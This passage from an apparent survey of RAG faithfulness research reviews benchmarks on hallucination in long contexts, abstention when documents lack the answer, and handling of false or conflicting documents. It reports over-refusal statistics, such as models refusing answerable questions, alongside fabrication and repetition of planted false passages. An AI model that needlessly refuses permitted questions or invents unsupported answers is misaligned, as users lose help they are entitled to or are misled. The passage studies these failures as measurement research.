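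In very short contexts, the share of relevant material seems to matter more than its position. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts with ten items (about 2,000–3,000 tokens) and detected no penalty for putting the relevant items in the middle. An exploratory test with 30 items suggested there might be one.

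### Hundreds of thousands of tokens

Two studies from 2026 distinguish failing to find a fact from making one up. Both generate their documents from templates, without a language model, so the right answers are known in advance.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models. Some questions have an answer in one document, some require combining several, and some ask about people, things or details that the documents don't include. The fabrication rate is the share of questions of this last kind that a model answers anyway:

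| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 | Fabrication at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | – | 6.4% | 7.7% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% |

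Longer contexts reduced accuracy more on questions that required combining documents than on those that required looking up a single fact. As the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder's accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on single-document questions and from 93% to 61% on questions that needed several documents. Models that were good at finding facts could still make up answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones.

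Roig stresses that every model fabricated more than 10% of the time at 200,000 tokens. But only 11 models were tested at that length, and they included just one of the five with rates below 10% at 128,000 tokens.

Eliav's results look almost like the opposite. The study tested five models on text about an invented world of 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both released well after most of Roig's. Recall was nearly perfect up to about 64,000–128,000 tokens and then dropped sharply. But in 5,760 questions about facts that weren't in the text, no model made up an answer. As the context approached a model's limit, the model refused to answer instead, up to 79–90% of the time.

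Newer models may have learned to decline to answer, or Eliav's questions may have made it more obvious that the fact was missing. Either way, a long context doesn't necessarily make models invent answers. In both studies, models had to find short facts in regular records, which is much easier than writing a report about those records.

### Agents that collect their own sources

A deep-research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Its context isn't fixed in advance, and the model that writes the report may never see the original pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators check each sentence against the material available to the writing model: a plan, one-page notes by other agents and a list of verified sources. If another agent misreports a web page in its note, the writing model can be faithful to the note and still mislead the reader.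 Checking the report only against the web would catch the error but attribute it to the writing model instead of the agent that wrote the note.

Most evaluations start from the cited page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. The cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. Both systems are from 2025, and the figures cover only claims that came with a citation.

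How much of each source a model sees can greatly affect how well its claims are supported. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing a small agent more of each source raised the share of cited claims with real support from 45% to 58%. When the researchers supplied the correct sources instead of letting the agent search, the share rose from 37% to the same 58%. Having the right page didn't help if the agent saw too little of it. Longer extracts didn't fix the search, and the agent still cited only about 40% of the evidence it should have.

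### What people have not labelled

Human labels are scarce for inputs as long as those models now handle. Belem and colleagues had people read only the two-document summaries because longer sets were too hard to analyse. The longest book in FABLES has 244,000 tokens, and Eliav's tests, which go up to 512,000, rely on a generated answer key. Such a key can't show whether a ten-page report on half a million tokens of contracts is faithful, or whether a detector would flag an unfaithful one.

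Labelling summaries of long documents can be affordable. FABLES cost $40 a summary, so labelling ten current models' summaries of another 26 novels would cost about $10,400. But FABLES relied on annotators who had already read the novels for pleasure, and nobody reads a company's maintenance records that way. At 250 words a minute, an annotator would need about 26 hours to read 512,000 tokens once, without checking any claims. The closest equivalent to the FABLES readers may be people who know the documents from their work, such as the lawyers on a long case, and their time costs far more than $40 a summary.

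## When the supplied documents do not contain the answer

A search often returns documents that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. Suppose a user asks whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or took public transport in 2009. The retrieved passage gives the share who drove alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling (12.8%) and public transport (3.5%) are from 2015. A model that answers "carpooling" is probably right, but the passage doesn't support that answer. To stay faithful, the model can abstain, or it can give a partial answer, saying that carpooling was ahead in 2015 and that the passage has no 2009 figures for either.

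### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the condition that the Dallas passage fails. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has at least one plausible answer given the information in the context. Unlike the "according to" test, this test doesn't require an existing answer, so a developer can run it before the model answers.

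A "plausible" answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the leaflet with the misprinted date is sufficient context for a question about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The definition also allows some common knowledge. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient context for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

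To label automatically whether a context is enough to answer a question, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to break the question into steps, work through them using the context, and then give a verdict. With one worked example in the prompt, the model matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult items. A method that checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the context matched on 81%, and it requires knowing the answer in advance.

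The researchers then sorted models' responses into correct answers, abstentions and "hallucinations", by which they mean wrong answers. These are the results on the human-labelled items, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
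| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost never wrong when the context was sufficient, but it answered wrongly more than a third of the time when the context was insufficient. The paper concludes from three larger sets of questions that models with insufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain. On the human-labelled items, however, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly, so the tendency evidently depends on the questions.

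Models also abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, because documents are supplied to help models answer, though Joren and colleagues call it paradoxical. The drop is a problem only where the documents don't contain the answer.

### Right answers that the documents don't support

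On the larger sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Most of those answers are probably factual but unfaithful. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that names the right role must have learned it in training. Other questions, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, can be guessed correctly 50% of the time. Both kinds of correct answer get full marks when scored against an answer key.

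A few of these answers may be faithful. One question asks how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The context has lists of events and winners, and a reader could work out the answer by comparing them, but the automatic labeller marked the context as insufficient, apparently because the question took too many steps to answer.

### FaithEval's unanswerable questions

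The Dallas question is one of about 2,400 questions that Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) built for *FaithEval* to test abstention. They took about 240 questions from each of ten existing datasets and had GPT-4o edit the accompanying documents to remove the sentences that supported the answer and, where necessary, add others to keep the text coherent. A second model checked the result, and then three crowdworkers judged each item, with more than 98% agreement. The tested models were told to answer "unknown" if the context lacked the information.

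Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, abstaining on 62.1% of the questions. GPT-4o abstained on 59.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 13.4%. Being good at answering questions didn't help models much with abstaining. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium got 75.8% right with the original documents but 7.4% with the edited ones.

Scores also varied greatly between the source datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 83.2% of the biomedical questions but only 22.8% of those from SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results. No model exceeded 25% on SearchQA. Either models are unusually prone to answer quiz questions from memory, or the edits left clues behind.

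Asking models to answer and then explain their reasoning raised the best score to 71.8%. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the scoring, which counted a response as an abstention if it mentioned "unknown", because a longer response has more chances to do so. A looser version of the scoring, which also accepted the word "not", raised Phi-3-medium's score from 7.4% to 25.3% but changed the scores of the two leading models by less than a percentage point.

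The task is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for particular countries and professions, includes it as a proxy for legal work with incomplete case materials. But a model that answered "unknown" to every question would score 100%, so the task needs a companion test of questions the model should answer. Ming and colleagues ran a similar check on another of their instructions, which told models to report conflicts between documents. On documents without conflicts, that instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85%.

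### Tests of both kinds of mistake

Newer benchmarks count needless refusals as well as unsupported answers. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies and products, then removed the relevant documents to make 54 unanswerable ones. Six more have contradictory or cut-off documents. These are some results from the English version:

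| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks highest in the first column, but it refused 20 of the 54 answerable questions. GPT-5 abstained almost as reliably with a quarter as many needless refusals, and Llama 3.1 8B was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Language also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 needlessly refused only eight of the same questions in the original Japanese. The test is small, and newer models have replaced all of these.

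*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models answered correctly and used language models to introduce flaws, such as a missing fact or a false premise. Some flaws were serious enough to require a refusal, while others were minor and the model was supposed to answer anyway. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all had a deliberate minor flaw, so it wouldn't refuse that often in ordinary use. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse needlessly more often (a correlation of −0.78).

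With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, refusing correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These scores are lower than the abstention rates above partly because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason out of six possible ones.

A fairer comparison asks the same question twice, once with a sufficient context and once with a version that lacks a key fact. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built 3,344 such pairs and tested 39 open-weight models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. By the published averages, 34 of the 39 answered without support more often than they needlessly abstained. (The paper's text has 35.)

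Twelve of Alibaba's Qwen models were tested both with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised the rate of unsupported answers in ten of them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6%, while needless abstentions fell from 6.4% to 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training which rewards only correct answers teaches models to try to answer every question. But reasoning cut the rate of unsupported answers for Qwen3.5-9B from 32.1% to 17.3%. That model also had the best score for pairs, with both a correct answer and a correct abstention on 64.4% of them.

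### How refusing can raise a faithfulness score

A score that counts unsupported claims can't penalize "I don't know", because that reply makes no claim about the subject. But if the reply is "the policy doesn't mention refunds" and the policy does mention them, the context contradicts the reply, and a strict checker should fail it.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured what happens when a prompt discourages invention. They inserted made-up facts into a very long text by Balzac and asked four models to find stated facts, draw inferences and recognise when information was missing. Their faithfulness score covers only the last of these. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The stricter one added an instruction to reply that the text didn't mention something if that was the case, and ended with "Don't make it up."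 Each cell shows the score with the standard prompt and then with the stricter one:

| Model | Faithfulness | Stated facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, all lengths | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 tokens | 73.0% → 90.0% | 89.0% → 72.0% | 88.0% → 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all lengths | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all lengths | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
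| Claude Haiku 4.5, all lengths | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |

At its maximum length, GPT-5 mini gained 17 points of faithfulness and lost 17 to 20 points on questions it could have answered. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more faithful with almost no such loss, and the prompt hardly affected the other two models. A developer therefore has to test such a prompt on the model that will use it.

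In the most extreme case, with the facts clustered around the middle of the text, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's scores for stated facts and inference from 60% to 0% and raised its faithfulness from 80% to 100%. The paper also attributes the model's low scores under a different clustering to the stricter prompt, but the model scored 0% for both stated facts and inference, and 100% for faithfulness, under both prompts. Each of these figures seems to come from only ten questions.

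### Coverage beside faithfulness

In a simplified example, the documents contain the answers to 70 of 100 questions. Any answer a model gives to those 70 is supported, and any answer it gives to the other 30 is not.

| | Always answers | Always refuses | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
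| Responses without an unsupported claim | 70% | 100% | 97% |
| Questions handled correctly | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Average of the first two rates | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The model that always refuses has the best faithfulness score but is useless. It ranks last by the share of questions handled correctly, though that share depends on how many of the questions the documents answer. If they answered only 30 of the 100, the model would score 70%. The average in the bottom row is a form of balanced accuracy and doesn't depend on this proportion.

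The simplest remedy is to report coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, next to faithfulness. Coverage alone is just as misleading. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) tracks how often a system extracts some value from a document, and acknowledges that this measure doesn't distinguish a correct value from a confident hallucination. In the example above, a perfect model would have a coverage of 70%, and a model with higher coverage must have answered some questions that the documents don't answer. Reporting coverage separately for answerable and unanswerable questions is better, but requires labelling them first.

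A developer can also adjust coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Joren and colleagues predicted errors by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk exceeded a chosen threshold. At the same coverage, this raised the share of answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though on one dataset it didn't help Gemma 2 27B. They didn't have the system abstain every time the context was insufficient, because models get many of those questions right. That makes sense for someone who wants true answers, but a company whose auditors must trace every claim to a document should have its system abstain in all of those cases and accept the lower coverage.

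### Penalties and partial answers

Another remedy is to penalise needless refusals, as FACTS Grounding does in a limited way with its check for evasive answers. Zhang and colleagues built this penalty into a training reward. When the context is insufficient, the model gets +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the context is sufficient, it gets +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

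These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Let p be the chance that the context is sufficient, and q the chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering earns pq − (1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so answering is better when

p > 2 / (3 + q).

If q is 0.8, the model should answer whenever p is above about 53%. That threshold is low for medical advice, and a larger penalty for unsupported answers would raise it.

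With paired contexts in the training data, the reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported answers from 56.6% to 18.1% on questions that require several facts, while needless abstentions rose only from 6.5% to 10.6%. Joren and colleagues had far less success adding "I don't know" to ordinary training data. They replaced a fifth of the training answers with it, choosing questions with insufficient context, but Mistral 7B's abstention rate on one dataset fell from 11.8% to 2.2%.

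Partial answers are harder to score, and most benchmarks don't account for them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave a partly correct answer zero. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, adds a "hedge" category for responses that decline to answer and then answer anyway. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but it can still group good replies with bad ones. For example, a model might reply that the passage has no 2009 figures for Dallas carpooling and public transport, then add either that carpooling led in 2015, which the passage supports, or that it therefore led in 2009 too, which the passage doesn't support. A grader therefore has to check the claims that follow the refusal.

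## When the supplied documents are false or disagree

A document can contain an answer and still be wrong, such as a visitor centre leaflet that says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1973 instead of 1937. A model that repeats the error passes a faithfulness test and fails a factuality test, and one that corrects it from memory does the opposite. Researchers disagree about which answer the model should give.

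### What should the model do?

The case for following the document is strongest when the user chose it. Someone who uploads a contract and asks for the notice period wants the period in that contract, even if it looks odd. The document may also be newer than the model's training data, and a colleague can check the answer against it. A model that silently corrects a document hides the mistake from the people who could fix it. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should train models to follow the supplied text even when it conflicts with what the models learned in training.

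The case for following the best evidence is strongest when the user didn't choose the documents. People who ask a search assistant a question may never look at the pages it retrieves. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, point to Google's AI summaries, which recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages. Those answers may well have been faithful to the pages. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the safe dose, and a model that learned that dose in training but repeats a misprint has failed that person. On this view, the model should weigh each page against what it has learned.

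A model can also report the document's claim and point out the conflict, for example by saying that the leaflet gives 1973 but the bridge opened in 1937. The user then has both answers and can investigate. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should recognise such a conflict and identify the passage responsible. Reporting both answers seems the best default, but a model with outdated knowledge will dispute documents that are correct, and users who get many false warnings will stop reading them.

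Instructions can settle much of the dispute. If the user writes "use only this document", the right answer is 1973, preferably attributed to the document. FACTS Grounding gives models an instruction of this kind and might well fail an answer that adds the true date. If the user asks whether the leaflet contains any mistakes, repeating 1973 doesn't help. Many requests are less clear than these.

Wu and colleagues tested three prompt wordings on GPT-4. The strict one began "You MUST absolutely strictly adhere to the following piece of context". The standard one told the model to use the context, and the loose one allowed it to use "reasonable judgment" based on its prior knowledge. GPT-4 followed the passages less often with the loose wording than with the strict one, and the difference grew with the model's confidence in its own answer.

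### How researchers plant false facts

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. The replacement was usually a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. Another version used deliberately absurd replacements, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

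They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of responses that give the original answer and pₛ the share that give the substitute. A low ratio counts as good. Responses that give neither answer drop out, so a model that gave the substitute 10% of the time and nonsense the other 90% would have a perfect ratio of zero. Researchers still use the swapped passages. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, for example, use them to test a method that makes a model favour words from its context.

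*ClashEval* varies the size of the errors in its passages. It has more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Wu and colleagues multiplied most of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The model answers each question once without the passage and once with it. Comparing the answers can show whether the model abandons a right answer for a false passage or keeps a wrong answer when the passage is right. Measuring both matters because a model could avoid the first mistake by ignoring every passage.

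After a swap, the rest of the passage may still point to the truth. The "counterfactual" task in *FaithEval* avoids this problem. Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science, picked a wrong option for each at random, and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats, the invented evidence is that wood is magnetic. Models are told to use only the context and score a point for choosing the false option. People given a sample of the questions chose the intended answer 95% of the time.

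Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA from facts about well-known people, places and things. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each, and the researchers replaced the key fact. A third of the 18,000 questions need one fact, and the rest need a chain of two to four facts, with either one or all false. In one chain, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American, and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. When asked who is the head of state of Moore's country, a model must answer Komšić. It gets no credit if it also mentions the true answer or denies the false one.

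### One passage under opposite rules

Suppose a model receives the passage about Taiwan and the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. Without the passage, it would have answered Germany. Here is how three of the scoring rules would treat four possible responses:

| Response | Longpre and colleagues | ConFiQA | *ClashEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan. | Success | Success | Failure |
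| Germany. | Failure | Failure | Success |
| The passage names Taiwan, but the US fought Germany. | Not counted | Failure | Unclear |
| I can't tell. | Not counted | No credit | No credit |

Most users would probably want the response in the third row, but no column clearly rewards it. Under ConFiQA's rule, it counts as stubbornness because it contains the original answer. A model that accurately reported every false passage and corrected it would get the same score as a model that never read the passages.

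*ClashEval* calls for one short answer, such as a year or a dose in milligrams, so its rule doesn't really cover a response that gives two.

### How often models repeat false documents

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took all three of the newer tests:

| Test | What the false passages are about | Repeated the error | How the test counts this |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClashEval* | Facts that GPT-4o had got right without the passage | 60.8% | Failure |
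| *FaithEval*, counterfactual task | School science, with invented evidence | 47.5% | Success |
| ConFiQA, single facts | Well-known people, places and things | 12.1% | Success |

GPT-4o appears to follow false documents more readily on *ClashEval* than on ConFiQA. One likely reason is that it knew ConFiQA's facts better. Bi and colleagues chose popular subjects that models would remember, while *ClashEval* includes questions about obscure villages and tennis partners, where GPT-4o may have had low confidence even in its correct answers. ConFiQA's strict matching must also lower the measured rate at which GPT-4o follows the passage, since about 31% of its responses counted as neither the passage's answer nor the original one.

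On the science questions in *FaithEval*, GPT-4o chose the correct option 96.3% of the time when it had no context. When it was given a false text and told to use only that text, it chose the false option less than half the time. Ming and colleagues count this as a serious failure of faithfulness, and given the instruction, they are right. A pupil doing homework would still be better off with a model that failed in this way, because it would repeat the false claim less often.

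The prompt can change these rates a lot. Bi and colleagues tried a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly. With this prompt, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer to 58.0% of the single-fact questions, up from 24.0%. Llama 3 8B's rate fell slightly, from 35.8% to 32.7%.

*ClashEval* also shows what models did when the passage was right and their own answer was wrong:

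| Model | Passage wrong: repeated it | Passage wrong: kept own right answer | Passage right: used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

These models are all versions from 2024 or earlier. Claude Opus repeated only about half as many false passages as GPT-4o but used correct ones equally often, so a model can evidently resist false documents better without ignoring good ones. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, which is half of 60.8%. The other models' figures are halved in the same way, apparently because they are shares of all the test cases, including those with a correct passage. Wu and colleagues point out that their dataset contains far more errors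 than ordinary search results would, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

Models are more likely to repeat small errors in a document than large ones. One *ClashEval* question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It still answered 20 mg when the researchers changed the document's figure to 300 mg, a tenfold error, but it answered 45 mg when they changed the figure to 45 mg, a 50% overdose. Misprints and outdated figures are often small errors, so models may be most likely to repeat the kinds of error that documents most often contain.

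Models also follow a passage less often when they are more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer when it did not have the passage. Each 10-point rise in probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the rate of following the passage for the type of question with the strongest effect, and a fall of about one point for the type with the weakest.

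The researchers used this pattern to correct answers. They ranked the answer given without the passage by its probability among other such answers, did the same for the answer given with the passage, and kept whichever ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. By the published figures, it repeated about 21% of the false passages instead of 61%, but rejected about 17% of the correct ones instead of 4%. The method works only with models whose probabilities are available.

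Adding four similar documents to each passage also reduced the share of false passages that models repeated, from 58.2% to 38.3% for GPT-4o (this was a separate run, so the starting figure differs a little from the one above) and from 28.7% to 23.7% for Claude Opus. But both models also used correct passages less often, and the drop was larger for Claude Opus (90.1% to 77.8%) than for GPT-4o (90.3% to 86.8%).

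The wording of a false claim can also affect how persuasive it is to a model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, expressed in 19 ways. Commands ("Don't forget that..."), emotional appeals and claims credited to an authority were more persuasive than average, while claims with "might" were less so. These were single sentences of the kind a user might write. If the pattern holds for retrieved pages, a false page that cites an official source would be more likely to mislead a model than a forum post that makes the same claim tentatively.

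### Larger and newer models

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually follow false text less. Longpre and colleagues found this in 2021 with T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions from the training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time and Llama 2 13B did so 55.3% of the time. The newer Llama 3 8B did so 35.8% of the time.

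Du and colleagues found the same trend in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, and most of the models trained to follow instructions also accepted fewer false claims than the untuned versions. Qwen3 models were an exception and accepted a large share of the false claims at every size, so the companies' training choices must matter as well as size. Larger models presumably know more and are more confident in what they know, which would explain the general trend. Bi and colleagues regard the trend as a decline in faithfulness, but someone worried about misinformation would consider it an improvement.

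Results from 2026 suggest that open models are still divided about what to do. Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether 39 models could tell a sufficient context from an insufficient one, included some questions with both a true and a false version of the passage. A model passed if it gave the passage's answer and also abstained once the key information was gone. Their results also show how often a model made the right choice between answering and abstaining, whatever answer it gave. From the two figures, one can work out how often the models that chose correctly went on to give the passage's answer:

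| Model | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 96% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 96% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 94% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 48% |

The models easily found the answer when the passage was true. When it was false, Gemma 4 gave an answer other than the passage's half the time, most likely the true one. The test covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out the leading closed models.

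Some models abstained more often when the passage was false. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, abstained on 14% of the true passages that contained the answer and on 46% of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as needless abstentions. Declining to repeat something false is arguably sensible, but a bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user that something is wrong with the document.

### Documents that contradict one another

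When two supplied documents disagree, a model can detect the conflict just by reading them. The best answer is also less controversial, because reporting both claims is faithful to the documents and doesn't mislead the user. Detectors may still give different verdicts on an answer that picks one side. MiniCheck needs only one supporting document, so it would probably accept the answer, while RT4CHART would probably reject it because its first pass checks for any contradiction.

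Older systems mostly followed the majority. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) altered the answer in some or all of the retrieved passages:

| Passages altered | Gave the original answer | Gave the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 28% |
| 75% | 22% | 49% |
| 100% | 0% | 68% |

With an even split, the model still leaned towards the original. Following the majority works well if the mistakes on different pages are independent, but badly if many pages copied the same mistake.

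*FaithEval*'s "inconsistent" task tests whether a model notices the disagreement. Each of its 1,500 questions comes with a document and an altered copy that supports a different answer. In one pair, the documents disagree about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The prompt tells the model to answer "conflict" if the context has conflicting information or several answers. These are some of the scores, all for models from 2024 or earlier:

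| Model | Noticed the conflict |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3% |
| Command R | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 4.0% |

Difficulty reading the documents doesn't explain the low scores. Command R answered 81% of the questions correctly from the original documents alone and 88% from the altered ones alone, but detected fewer than half of the conflicts. Larger models often did better here than smaller ones from the same company, although they usually do worse when given a single false document. Greater knowledge makes a model less likely to follow a false document, but it probably also helps the model detect that two documents disagree.

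The instruction makes the task easier by specifying what to look for. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary documents from 85% to 83%, a smaller loss than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Developers seem to find the inconsistent task more useful than the counterfactual one about magnetic wood. Of the two, *Thomson* uses only the inconsistent task, which it connects with finding contradictions in legal material.

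*FaithEval*'s conflicts are also artificial. *WikiContradict* (2024) uses real contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified. Annotators isolated the conflicting passages, made them understandable on their own and wrote questions about the points of disagreement. The models of the time often failed to recognise or handle these contradictions. With only 253 cases, the benchmark is too small to separate models with similar scores.

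Documents can disagree without any of them being wrong. If two people share a name, two pages can give different birth years for that name and both be right, while a third page gives a year that fits neither. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces RAMDocs, which mixes documents that support several valid answers with misinformation. A system has to keep the valid answers and drop the false ones. The paper also presents MADAM-RAG, a system in which separate agents answer from individual documents and debate the results. It beat the alternatives, but its best score on RAMDocs was only 34.4%.

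The RAMDocs paper also tests MADAM-RAG on *FaithEval*'s conflicting documents, but counts only one answer as correct. A system that ignores the altered document and gives the original answer passes under this rule, but fails under *FaithEval*'s, which requires it to report the conflict.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Nearly all of these tests rely on errors that researchers planted, which may differ from the errors in real documents. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out in a review of earlier work that swapping a name can damage the grammar of a passage. When Longpre and colleagues had people check their ordinary swaps, 84% read as grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. A swap can also produce an absurd claim, such as a war with Taiwan in 1917. A model that rejects that claim may be reacting to the absurdity, and might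 accept a more plausible mistake.

Planted errors also tend to follow a pattern that a program can learn. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark of conflicts between Chinese and English documents, based on RAMDocs, and a system for handling them. The system beat single calls to a language model, but a simple program with fixed rules got a perfect score because the documents followed templates. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, their system did worse than the single calls, so a good score on the first version was weak evidence of how well a system would handle ordinary text.

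*CUB* (2025) provides broader evidence, testing seven methods for improving how models use their context on nine models and three datasets. Many of the methods looked better on simple synthetic data than on naturally occurring examples, and most didn't work for every kind of context that a search might return. These results are a good reason to distrust a method that has succeeded only on swapped passages, but they don't show whether models in general follow real errors more or less often than planted ones.

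Passages that a benchmark treats as correct also need checking. An example in the *ClashEval* paper gives 49.45 seconds as the true Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. The error may be limited to one question, but a model that rightly doubted the passage would have lost a point.

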